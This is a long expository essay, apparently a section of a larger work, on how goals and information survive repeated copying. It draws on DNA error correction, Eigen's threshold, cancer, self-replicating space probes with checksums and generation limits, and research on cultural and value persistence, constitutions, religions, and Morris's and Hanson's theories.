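Cells keep DNA copying errors rare in several ways. In round figures, the enzyme that copies DNA initially inserts about one wrong base in 100,000, then removes about 99% of these mistakes. A separate repair system compares the new strand with the old one and corrects about 99% of those that remain. A human cell copies about six billion bases each time it divides, so 60,000 initial errors would fall to 600 after the first round of correction and to about six after the second.

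The second check works only while the cell can tell which strand is the original. If the check misses an error, the next round of copying produces a DNA molecule with the error on both strands, so comparing them no longer reveals it. The cell has no separate record of its ancestors' DNA to compare against. From then on, only selection can remove the error, and only if the error harms the organism.

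In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen calculated how much information selection can preserve. Suppose a sequence of L bases reproduces s times as fast as its mutants, and copying gets each base wrong with probability u. A new copy is perfect with probability (1 − u)^L, which is very nearly e^(−uL). The original sequence can persist only if its perfect copies still multiply faster than the mutants, which means

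s × e^(−uL) > 1.

The longest sequence that selection can maintain is therefore

L ≈ ln(s) ÷ u.

Beyond this length, errors build up faster than selection removes them, and the original sequence is lost among its mutants. The inputs below are illustrative.

| Reproductive advantage (s) | Error rate per base (u) | Longest sequence (L) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 1 in 10,000 | about 100 bases |
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | about 23,000 bases |
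| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | about 46,000 bases |
| 10 | 1 in 1 million | about 2.3 million bases |

Raising the advantage from 10 to 100 only doubles the possible length, but making copying 100 times as accurate allows a sequence 100 times as long. Viruses fit the general pattern. Most RNA viruses cannot proofread their copies and have genomes of around 10,000 bases. Coronaviruses, which can proofread, have genomes of about 30,000 bases.

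The formula also implies a problem for settlers who plan to win the race for space first and pursue their goals afterwards. A postponed goal hardly handicaps them, so competition is less likely to eliminate it, but it also gives them no advantage over settlers who have lost it. This means that s is 1 and ln(s) is 0, so selection cannot preserve any of the goal, however short its description. Unless the settlers check and repair the goal, copying errors will gradually destroy it, as mutations destroyed cats' ability to taste sugar.

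### Rebellion within an organism

A human body has about 30 trillion cells, and a cell that divides without restraint can leave more descendants in the short run. Cells limit this by repairing damaged DNA, and many destroy themselves if the damage is too great. The immune system kills some of the abnormal cells that survive. Most cells can also divide only a limited number of times, because the protective caps on their chromosomes get shorter with each division.

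Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, estimates that a human lifetime involves about 10,000 trillion cell divisions. About one person in five develops cancer. If each case began with one failed division, roughly one division in 50,000 trillion would fail. The body's defences against cancer are extremely reliable for each division, but there are so many divisions that the defences still fail in about a fifth of people.

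Better defences against cancer are possible. Elephants have many more cells than people but seem to die of cancer less often. This may be partly because they have about 20 versions of a gene that helps damaged cells destroy themselves, while people have one. Selection has little effect on diseases that strike after animals have finished reproducing, so bodies have no more protection than their ancestors needed to leave descendants. A civilisation that wanted to last a billion years could not assume that the safeguards that protected it for its first thousand years would be enough.

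Cancer usually dies with its host, but some cancers can spread to new hosts. A tumour that began in a single dog several thousand years ago still passes from dog to dog during mating. It has outlived generations of its hosts, which makes it one of the longest-lived cell lineages to have come from a mammal's body. This survival does not benefit dogs, so durability alone is not evidence that a system has kept the goals of the larger system it came from.

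Genes can also spread at the expense of the animal that carries them, which is why biologists call some of them "selfish". Normally an animal passes each of its two copies of a gene to about half of its offspring. In house mice, one stretch of DNA disables sperm that lack it, and a male with a single copy can pass it to more than 90% of his young. Other genes are then passed on less often, so selection favours any that can suppress this effect. Cells also use chemical marks to silence stretches of DNA that make extra copies of themselves. These measures have often come too late, since nearly half of human DNA consists of such stretches or their remains, most of them now inactive.

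Two features of development reduce these conflicts. An animal usually grows from a single cell, so its cells begin with the same genes, and competing with each other would do little to spread those genes. Many animals also set aside the cells that will become eggs and sperm early in life. A mutation that helps a skin cell multiply may kill the animal, but the animal's offspring will not inherit it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that institutions could similarly restart stored copies of an original mind that has been sheltered from later experience.

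But eggs and sperm also carry mutations. A child has about 60 to 70 that neither parent inherited, and its own children start from the altered version. An institution that restarts the same stored mind each time would not accumulate changes in this way.

### Self-replicating space probes

In a debate about aliens, several authors have asked whether machines that reproduce would have the same problems as cells. A self-replicating probe, often called a von Neumann probe after the mathematician John von Neumann, would land in another star system, build copies of itself from local materials and send them on. If such probes are feasible, their apparent absence from our solar system is part of the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens who have had plenty of time to reach us.

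Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, proposes that self-replicating probes deteriorate from one generation to the next because of manufacturing errors. Even if the stored plans remained perfect, a slightly inaccurate lathe would make parts for an even less accurate lathe, and eventually a probe could not build another.

He takes the idea from ribosomes, the structures in cells that make proteins. Ribosomes contain proteins themselves, so faulty ribosomes can make faultier ones. In a simple version of the mathematics, each generation has an unavoidable error rate a and also inherits a fraction b of the previous generation's errors:

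next error rate = a + b × present error rate.

If a is 1% and b is 0.5, the error rate settles at 2%. If b is 1.2, it reaches about 26% after ten generations and keeps rising faster. Cells normally keep b below the threshold of 1, so reproduction does not have to end in breakdown.

In Kowald's model of self-replicating probes, each generation works 95% as well as the last, and a probe that falls below 10% of the original quality can no longer reproduce. This happens after 45 generations, because 0.95^45 is just under 0.1. With stars five light-years apart, the probes never get beyond 225 light-years. They also slow down as they deteriorate, taking 29,000 years to cover the first 100 light-years and 114,000 years to cover the next 100.

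The result depends heavily on the assumed loss per generation. At 1% instead of 5%, the probes would last about 230 generations and travel roughly 1,150 light-years. Crossing the galaxy in five-light-year steps would take about 20,000 generations, so each could lose only about 0.01% of its quality.

Kowald accepts that engineers could build a probe accurate enough to avoid the problem, but he thinks nobody would want to. More accurate manufacturing takes longer, and the builders would prefer results within their own lifetimes, which he puts at a few thousand years at most. This is a weak argument for goal preservation, because a civilisation trying to fix its goals for a billion years would care about results long after its present members had died. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, object more generally that explanations of this kind require everyone to have similar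 motives. A single religious movement, or a group trying to escape from its rulers, might send better probes.

Armstrong and Sandberg avoid most of the difficulty of reliable copying by reducing the number of generations. In their plan, a civilisation launches probes directly at every galaxy it can reach, and each probe that arrives builds the equipment to launch others at nearly every star in that galaxy. Two or three generations would be enough. They do not calculate how reliably a probe could copy itself, but even with Kowald's 5% loss per generation, a third-generation probe would work about 86% as well as the original. They suggest that with so few steps, a civilisation might also keep its colonies' motives alike.

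This is a good answer to errors in reproduction, but goals could also change at other times, and counting only generations of probes would miss those changes. A probe might travel for billions of years before building its first copy, and its stored information would have to survive the journey. Any colony it founded could then go on learning and editing itself for billions more.

Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, replies to Kowald more directly. He proposes error-correcting codes, a limit on the number of generations, and precise measurement and calibration during manufacture. The codes would protect the plans, but Kowald's probes fail even when their plans are perfect, so the reply depends mainly on calibration. A probe could, for instance, check its measuring tools against the wavelength of light that a particular kind of atom emits, which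 is the same in every star system. Each generation would then correct its tools against a fixed standard instead of inheriting its parent's inaccuracies.

### Mutant probes

Other authors worry more about probes that reproduce too well. Wiley describes an argument by the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman that a cautious civilisation would never build self-replicating probes, because a mutation might remove the limits on their reproduction. The probes could then spread like a cancer and convert the whole galaxy into more probes.

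Wiley replies that exploring the galaxy would take about 100 billion replications, roughly one per star, while a human body goes through 100,000 times as many cell divisions. He infers that the risk of a cancerous probe would be about 100,000 times smaller than one person's risk of cancer, even if engineers did nothing to reduce it. If a person's lifetime risk of cancer is one in five, the risk of a cancerous probe would be about two in a million.

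The estimate assumes that building a probe is as safe as dividing a cell. But selection has shaped the cell's defences against cancer over many millions of years, as animals with poor defences left fewer descendants. The first civilisation to launch probes would have no earlier attempts to learn from. One failure could also be far worse than one cancer, because a runaway probe would not die with its host.

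Unlike evolution, engineers can foresee a danger and design against it. Wiley mentions the physicist Frank Tipler's idea that a probe could contain restrictions that would stop any mutant from functioning. A checksum might be enough. This is a number calculated from a file, and it almost always changes if the file does. A new probe could compare its checksum with the correct one and would not start if they differed.

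According to Eigen's formula, if a checksum stops all mutants from reproducing, the original plans survive as long as each probe produces, on average, more than one perfect copy that survives to reproduce in turn. A probe that makes two copies, both of which survive if they are perfect, needs more than a 50% chance of making each one correctly. A harmless goal can persist this way even if it gives the probe no advantage over rivals, because the checksum selects against changes to it.

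Another possibility is to limit how many generations of probes can be made. *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (Ellery, 2022) takes this idea from chromosomes, whose protective caps shorten as cells divide and so limit the number of divisions. But most cancers get around this limit by switching on an enzyme that rebuilds the caps. A probe's generation counter would likewise need protection from the mutations it was meant to contain. A limit of three generations would suit Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, but probes that crossed the galaxy in short steps would need a limit in the thousands, which would restrain a runaway lineage much less.

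Some mutants might prey on other probes. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (Chen, Ni and Ong, 2022) used standard equations for populations of predators and prey and concluded that such mutants would not stop the probes from spreading. Wiley also thinks predators would struggle to catch probes that keep moving outwards at high speed. These arguments matter for the Fermi paradox, which concerns only whether any probes would arrive. A civilisation that wanted to keep its goals would also care whether those probes were still carrying out their mission or had become predators.

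### What designed systems can copy from life

Designed systems can use life's methods of preserving information and, unlike cells, can also keep distant backups of the original. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012) show in *Indefinite survival through backup copies* that the number of backups can grow slowly. If each has an independent probability µ of being destroyed in each period, growth with the logarithm of time is enough to give the information a non-zero chance of surviving for ever. If µ is 10%, the number of copies need only reach about 13 after a billion periods. Sandberg and Armstrong expect dangers that affect every copy at once to set the limit in practice.

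Natural selection is much less useful as a model for keeping goals, because it preserves whatever helps a lineage reproduce in its present circumstances. The same process kept the protein histone H4 and discarded parental care in the common cuckoo. A civilisation that left its goals to selection could expect to keep them only while they were useful to their holders. To keep them after that, it would have to judge copies of its goals by how closely they matched the original.

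Errors are easier to correct in manufacturing than in goals. A probe can recover the correct length of a part by measuring the light from an atom, even if all its tools are faulty, but no physical measurement can show what a civilisation's founders wanted.

Histone H4, a protein that helps pack DNA, is nearly the same in peas and cattle. This is an encouraging precedent, because it shows that a system can keep a fixed core through enormous changes elsewhere. But the histone's task has also stayed much the same, whereas a civilisation would have to keep applying its goals to new situations.

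Engineers could make a system's goals more stable by preventing it from learning. *To evolve or not to evolve* proposes self-replicating machines on the Moon, with fixed connection strengths in their neural networks so that they could not learn during operation, and error-correcting codes to prevent evolution. This may suit machines that build roads or solar panels in a familiar place. A civilisation that expected to meet new dangers would risk extinction if it did the same, like De Lisle and colleagues' populations, which died out when their circumstances changed faster than they could.

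## What history and cultural evolution show about lasting values

People copy values from their parents, neighbours and teachers, so human history, like the history of life, is a record of what lasts through repeated copying. Human history is far shorter, but it includes the kinds of goals people want to preserve and some deliberate attempts to preserve them.

### How fast culture changes

The best figures for the speed of cultural change concern objects, because archaeologists can measure objects but not their makers' values. In *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, Perreault (2012) compared 573 rates of change in the dimensions of objects such as arrowheads, pots and houses with 503 rates for the bodies of living and fossil animals. Over 1,000 years, a typical dimension changed by about 42% in objects and 6% in animals. Over a month, both changed by about 1%.

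Objects and animals both change more slowly when measured over longer periods, partly because many changes later reverse. In Perreault's fitted model, which uses a logarithmic scale, a typical change in an object is about 16 times as large over 1,000 years as over one year. For animals the factor is about 4. A steady trend would give a factor of 1,000, and a random walk about 32. The objects therefore seem to have changed less over long periods than Hanson's random walk would predict, though the comparison is rough because measurement errors make short-term changes look larger than they are. Perreault also warns that archaeologists may mistake a very fast change for the arrival of a different people, so his sample may leave out the fastest cases.

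In 2020 Ben Lambert, Armand Leroi and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. According to Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020), they tracked pop songs, 19th-century novels, medical articles and American cars over about 50 years each, and found that these changed roughly as fast as a dozen animal populations, including Darwin's finches. Fashions varied considerably in the short term, but the average changed slowly. The researchers attribute this to "some constraining force", as quoted in Cosmos' *Modern culture actually isn't evolving that quickly*. Leroi suspects that people like things to be moderately new, which would keep the average from changing very fast.

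The conclusions differ mainly because the teams chose different comparisons. Leroi's animals have generations of about a year. Perreault objects that biologists should ask how fast an animal with a human lifespan would evolve, and Leroi agrees that even the slowest of his cultural objects changes faster than human biology. His animals also evolved unusually quickly. Scientific American reports that biologists had studied them in the hope of seeing evolution within decades.

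The result also depends on the units. Perreault measured proportional change, while Leroi's team measured change relative to the variation within a population. If the average song lengthens from 200 to 220 seconds, and song lengths have a standard deviation of 40 seconds, the average has risen by 10% but by only half a standard deviation. The choice of objects may also have affected the result, since Leroi had no data on computers or phones, which he expects would have changed very fast.

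None of these objects is a value, and Perreault says it is unclear whether his findings extend to social norms or institutions. Japanese smiths have made swords by essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years, even though Japan abolished the warrior class that carried them, so a craft can evidently outlast the way of life it served. The same kinds of cultural trait may still tend to change slowly in different societies. *Evolution of cultural traits occurs at similar relative rates*, a 2014 paper, compares regions of the world and finds that the relative rates at which traits change are similar across them. If values behaved in the same way, historians could use one region's past to judge which goals were likely to last in another.

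### Forty years of surveys

The World Values Survey measures values more directly, though only since 1981. By 2022 it had asked the same 40 questions of more than 400,000 people in 76 countries, each surveyed at least twice. Since interviewers first asked which qualities are important in a child, the share of people mentioning obedience has fallen from 39% to 18% in Australia and risen from 32% to 49% in Pakistan. Both changes are more than twice the original gap between the two countries.

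Countries' values moved apart on 27 of 40 survey questions, although many social scientists had expected trade and mass media to make values more alike. The spread between countries more than doubled on whether homosexuality can be justified, and rose by 42% on whether children should be obedient. Most of the divergence came from rich Western countries moving away from the rest of the world, and it has slowed in recent rounds of the survey. Meanwhile, neighbouring countries have become more alike.

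Rising wealth does not seem to change values in the same way everywhere. Income per head roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong between 2000 and 2020, from about $25,000 to about $50,000. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada but only from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. Values can also diverge within a country. Americans' opinions on political issues became more polarised between 1988 and 2024, mainly because opposing groups moved further apart between 2008 and 2020.

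People can change their survey answers without changing their goals. Parents who want their children to do well, for example, may stop prizing obedience when employers start to reward initiative. The surveys are therefore better evidence of change in what people approve of than in what they ultimately want. But people who hope to preserve tolerance or piety for a million years usually care about attitudes like these, some of which have shifted a long way in 40 years.

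### Differences that have lasted for centuries

Economists have found signs that other attitudes last much longer. In 1970 Ester Boserup proposed that the plough had shaped ideas about women's work. Pulling a plough, or controlling the animal that pulls it, takes a lot of strength, so men did more of the farming where people used ploughs than where they used hoes. Boserup thought that people in ploughing societies came to see the home as women's natural place, and kept this belief after they stopped farming.

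*On the Origins of Gender Roles* (Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn, 2013) tested this by matching records of 1,265 ethnic groups to the languages people speak today, to estimate what share of each country's population descends from plough users. It then compared countries, allowing for income, climate and several features of their ancestors' societies. If everyone in a country had plough-using ancestors, the share of women in the labour force in 2000 was about 12 percentage points lower than if nobody did. The average across countries was 51%. Women's share of seats in parliament was about 5 points lower.

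Alesina and colleagues found that people have less equal gender norms today if their ancestors lived on land suited to wheat, barley and rye, which benefit more from ploughing than sorghum and millet do. They compared types of land because societies that already wanted women at home might have been readier to adopt the plough, whereas attitudes did not determine which crops the land would support. They also studied immigrants' children who had grown up in the same country. Those with plough-using ancestors held less equal views about gender, which suggests that families passed on part of the difference.

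Differences between societies can last even if their values change. Suppose 20% of women work outside the home in one country and 32% in another, and a century later the figures are 50% and 62%. The 12-point gap has survived, but attitudes in both countries have changed. Something like this has happened in the West, where nearly everyone's ancestors used the plough and attitudes to working women have changed radically since the 1960s. Past use of the plough may help to predict which countries have less equal norms, but it has not kept those norms fixed.

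When the Black Death reached Germany in 1348–50, people in many towns accused Jews of poisoning wells and murdered them. *Persecution Perpetuated* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2012) compared 325 towns where Jews had lived in the Middle Ages. Attacks on Jews in the 1920s were six times as likely in towns where these massacres had happened as in the other towns, and the Nazi Party's share of the vote in 1928 was 1.5 times as high. The party won only 2.6% nationally that year, so the difference in vote share was probably about one percentage point.

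The first figure rests on few events. In a summary of their work, Voigtländer and Voth count 20 pogroms in the 1920s, 19 of them in towns with a record of medieval violence against Jews. One more pogrom in one of the other towns would have roughly halved the ratio. But towns with medieval massacres also sent more letters to a Nazi newspaper and deported a higher proportion of their Jews, so the pattern does not depend on pogroms alone.

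No institution was responsible for preserving this hatred, yet it seems to have survived even where hardly any Jews lived for centuries. Local custom may have helped. The Bavarian town of Deggendorf celebrated a massacre of 1337 every year until 1968. The link with the Middle Ages was weaker in trading cities and cities that grew quickly after 1750, where people had more contact with outsiders. If that contact explains the difference, isolation helps values last, and a civilisation whose members kept meeting outsiders would find its values harder to preserve.

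Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn looked for a more general cause of persistence in *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change* (2021). The customs of earlier generations are a more useful guide to life when conditions change little from one generation to the next. Giuliano and Nunn used reconstructions of past climates from the year 500 to 1900 to estimate how much conditions had varied between generations. They found that people whose ancestors lived with more variation attach less importance to tradition today. This gives some reason to expect values to change quickly while technology does, and to settle down if technology stops changing.

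### Whether the persistence is real

Neighbouring places resemble one another in many ways, which can make two unrelated things appear connected. Suppose 300 towns form 30 clusters of 10, and all the towns in a cluster are identical. A researcher who treats them as 300 independent cases really has only 30. Her t statistic, which is the size of an effect divided by its estimated uncertainty, will be too large by a factor of

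√(300 ÷ 30) ≈ 3.2.

A t statistic of 3.3 would normally arise by chance about one time in 1,000, but here its true value is about 1, which arises by chance nearly one time in three.

In *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Kelly looked for relationships between maps of random noise. Even when nearby points were only modestly alike, the usual calculations greatly exaggerated the evidence for a relationship. In *Understanding Persistence*, he applied three checks for spatial trends to 25 studies from leading journals. The effects typically shrank by more than half, and most of the well-known results were no longer statistically significant.

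His 2020 slides on the same work list the plough and the medieval massacres as examples of this literature. They also suggest that researchers may try many analyses until one works, and that journals may prefer striking results. In a newer version of *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Conley and Kelly (2024) propose another test, which replaces the historical cause with spatial noise. If the noise predicts the modern outcome about as well as the supposed cause, the original result is poor evidence. In a similar test of 20 studies, few did much better than noise.

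The plough study partly addresses this problem. Alesina and colleagues found similar results when they compared people within the same country, and even within the same district, so broad differences between continents cannot be the whole explanation. Their comparison of immigrants' children also holds present surroundings constant, but it does not fully solve the problem because those families' home countries still resemble their neighbours.

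Voigtländer and Voth report that allowing for economic and geographical differences between towns did not affect their main result. The weaker link in trading cities also fits their explanation. They found this weaker link both in northern German cities that belonged to the Hanseatic League, a medieval trading alliance, and in southern German cities that were more open to trade, so it is less likely to reflect a peculiarity of one region. Some attitudes still plausibly lasted for centuries in both cases, but Kelly's results are a good reason to suspect that the published effects are too large.

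### Constitutions, states and scriptures

In these studies, any values that lasted did so without anyone planning it. People who write constitutions, by contrast, try to bind their successors. Thomas Jefferson thought no generation had the right to do this and proposed that every constitution expire after 19 years. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), the political scientists Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found that, even without such a rule, about half of the constitutions written since 1789 lasted no more than roughly 19 years.

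If the risk were the same for every constitution in every year, it would be

ln 2 ÷ 19 ≈ 3.6% a year.

At that rate only about one constitution in 5,700 would reach 237 years, the present age of the United States constitution. Its survival could be luck, but more likely some constitutions are much safer than others. Elkins and his co-authors found that constitutions tend to last longer if they are easier to amend, if more groups helped make them, and if they are more detailed. The finding about amendment is a problem for anyone who wants to keep goals fixed, because a constitution may survive by letting people change what it requires.

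Germany's Basic Law of 1949 protects the principle of human dignity from any amendment. In 1957 the country's constitutional court upheld a law that made sex between men a crime, and in 2017 parliament allowed same-sex couples to marry. The protected words stayed the same between those years, but people's understanding of them changed. In France, some goals have outlasted the constitutions that stated them. The country has replaced its constitution many times since 1791, but the present one still appeals to the Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789.

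States can last longer than constitutions, but age does not seem to make them safer. In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Marten Scheffer and colleagues analysed the lifespans of hundreds of premodern states. The risk that a state would end rose steeply during its first two centuries or so and then levelled off. MacAskill's lock-in escape velocity requires the opposite, that a regime become safer as it ages. The finding does not refute him, because premodern rulers had none of the technology he has in mind, but it is evidence that a long life alone does not make a state secure.

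The survival of a state and its name is also weak evidence that its goals have endured. The eastern Roman Empire lasted until 1453, nearly 1,500 years after Augustus became the first emperor, and its people still called themselves Romans. But most of them spoke Greek, and they had given up the gods Augustus worshipped for Christianity more than a thousand years earlier.

Scriptural religions have done better than most states at preserving texts and practices. The Jewish scribes known as the Masoretes counted the words and letters of the Hebrew Bible so that later copyists could find mistakes. A copy of the Book of Isaiah among the Dead Sea Scrolls is about 1,000 years older than the main medieval manuscripts but has largely the same text. Many Jews still keep a weekly day of rest, as their ancestors did more than 2,000 years ago.

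Even so, believers have often changed their practices while keeping the same texts. Jews stopped sacrificing animals after the Romans destroyed the Temple in AD 70, although the instructions for sacrifice remain in the Torah. Medieval church leaders condemned lending at interest as a serious sin, but few Christians now object to mortgages. A believer might answer that the goal was always to serve God and that only the means have changed. That may be true, but a founder who wanted the particular practice to last would still have failed to preserve it.

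The religions people remember are the ones that lasted. Suppose 1,000 traditions each have a 0.3% chance of disappearing every year. Two or three would survive for 2,000 years by luck, and people might wrongly conclude that these had a special ability to last. A religion may also keep a goal that threatens its own survival. The Shakers, a Christian group that began in 18th-century England and had thousands of members in America at its height, required everyone to be celibate. They could grow only by converting or adopting outsiders, and hardly any are left.

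### Morris's theory of energy and values

In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), the historian Ian Morris argues that large changes in values follow a pattern because the way a society captures energy determines which values work best for it, and competition between societies spreads those values.

Hunter-gatherers move around in small groups and own little, so it is hard for anyone to dominate the others. They tend to value equality, but also to accept a fair amount of violence. Farming supports much larger populations, and farming states depended on a lot of organised and often forced labour. Their people mostly accepted kings, landlords and the authority of men over women. They were less tolerant of private violence, which disrupted production and taxation. Industrial societies that burn fossil fuels need educated workers who can change jobs and move, and have come to favour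 political and sexual equality and to tolerate violence even less. Morris thinks there are limits to how much values change. People everywhere care about fairness, love and loyalty, but they disagree about what these require. For example, a medieval peasant could think it fair for a lord to rule him.

The plough study supports the general idea, since it suggests that two kinds of farming produced different views about women. But if those views lasted long after most people had left farming, values can lag far behind the method that produced them, which is a difficulty for the idea. Ancient Athens is an exception, since it was a farming society with slavery, yet its male citizens valued political equality. The different paths of Canada and Hong Kong suggest that similar modern economies can support different values for at least some decades. These cases don't refute Morris's theory, because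 it deals with averages over thousands of years, but they make it less useful for predicting what a particular society will value.

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who replied to Morris in the same book, distinguishes the values people happen to hold from those they ought to hold. People who believe in equality do so because they think it is right, and might give up the belief if they thought it was only a way to run a factory. Her objection is mainly about whether values can be true. It would affect Morris's forecast if people's judgement of what is right could withstand economic pressure for a very long time, as the Shakers' did, though the group suffered greatly for it.

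### Hanson's theory of cultural drift

Morris assumes that competition keeps values suited to their circumstances, but Hanson thinks it no longer does. His 2018 essay was about values changing in general, but in *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024) he argues that modern culture is drifting towards values that make it less likely to survive.

Hanson explains this with four parameters. Healthy cultural evolution needs a wide variety of cultures and strong selection among them. It also needs conditions to change slowly, and each culture to drift slowly when nothing is selecting it. A few centuries ago the world had a vast number of peasant cultures, and famine, disease and war regularly destroyed those with harmful customs. Since then, most of these cultures have merged into a few large ones whose elites copy one another. Peace, wealth and medicine have weakened selection. Technology changes the conditions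 of life within a generation, and people admire activists who change their society's norms. He therefore thinks all four parameters have moved in the wrong direction.

He expects this trouble in only some of what people learn from one another. Thousands of companies compete, so a bad way of running a warehouse soon disappears. Values that nearly everyone in a large culture shares face no such competition, because no nearby group lacks them.

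A simple model, which is not Hanson's, shows how the parameters work together. Suppose a culture's values can be some distance from those that would best help it survive. In each generation, selection removes a fraction k of that distance, and chance adds a random step with a typical size of 1. The typical distance from random drift eventually settles at

1 ÷ √(1 − (1 − k)²).

If changing conditions also move the best values by v in the same direction each generation, the culture lags behind those values by v ÷ k. Variety and selection determine k, and internal drift determines the size of the random steps. The table assumes that v is 1.

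| Share of the distance removed each generation (k) | Typical distance from random drift | Lag behind changing conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2 | 2 |
| 10% | 2.3 | 10 |
| 1% | 7.1 | 100 |
| 0% | grows without limit | grows without limit |

When selection weakens, the lag grows much faster than the effect of random drift. In this model, a culture with weak selection would be in most danger while its circumstances were changing quickly.

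Hanson's main evidence is falling fertility. Women worldwide had about five children each on average in the 1960s and now have a little over two. In most rich countries the average is well below the about 2.1 needed to keep a population stable. He blames norms that have spread through world culture, such as long education, late marriage and intensive parenting. A population with 1.4 children per woman shrinks by a third in each generation, and after ten generations it is less than 2% of its original size.

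Some small groups have kept very different norms. The Amish, a Christian group in North America that avoids much modern technology, number about 400,000 and double roughly every 20 years. At that rate, there would be eight billion of them in about 290 years. Hanson thinks groups like the Amish and ultra-Orthodox Jews could eventually replace the present world culture, though he doesn't treat the 290-year figure as an exact forecast. He also expects innovation to slow as the world's population shrinks.

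However, low fertility may not be evidence that values have changed. Reliable contraception, expensive housing and better jobs for women would reduce births even if everyone wanted exactly what their grandparents wanted. The rise of high-fertility groups would also mean that selection was still working, though slowly. Hanson could accept this and still be worried, because selection would correct low fertility by replacing people who have few children with the descendants of people who have many.

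The World Values Survey is also evidence against his claim that variety has fallen, because countries have moved apart on most of its questions since 1981. Neighbouring countries have become more alike, however, which fits part of his account, and the survey does not cover the centuries in which peasant cultures disappeared. It also measures differences between countries' average answers, while his argument depends on whether there are separate cultures that can succeed or fail independently. Countries might disagree more about divorce and still have the same low birth rates. Still, the survey weakens the claim that a single world culture is taking over everyone's values.

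Hanson's theory also concerns whether values help a culture survive, and people may care about other things. Someone who welcomes equality between the sexes would not want to give it up just because a less equal society had more children. Selection would not return a culture to its earlier values either, unless those values still helped it spread. Hanson has suggested that governments adopt a measurable long-term goal and use betting markets to choose the policies most likely to achieve it. This might keep a society alive, but its members would have to choose the goal well, because the markets would not help them decide what was worth preserving.

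### When technology stops changing

Morris and Hanson mostly explain a period of continuing technological change, but their accounts have different implications for a time when technology has stopped changing. On Morris's account, values would settle once people stopped finding better ways to capture energy. Societies would have as long as they needed to adjust, and those with unsuitable values would lose ground, so the values that lasted would be the ones that suited the final method of capturing energy. Today's values would last only if the economy built on that method still needed people to be educated, mobile and peaceful.

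Hanson's account leaves the outcome less certain. An end to technological change would remove most of the lag in the last column of the table, because the best values would stop changing. It would also make tradition a better guide, which might reduce internal drift if Giuliano and Nunn are right. But chance would still change values a little in each generation, and weak selection in a uniform world would do little to correct this, so values could keep drifting for as long as that world survived.

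The result would be different if many separate cultures formed again, for example in distant settlements, and those with harmful values died out. Selection would then keep the survivors' values close to whatever helped them spread, and would remove a cherished value that slowed their spread as readily as a harmful one.
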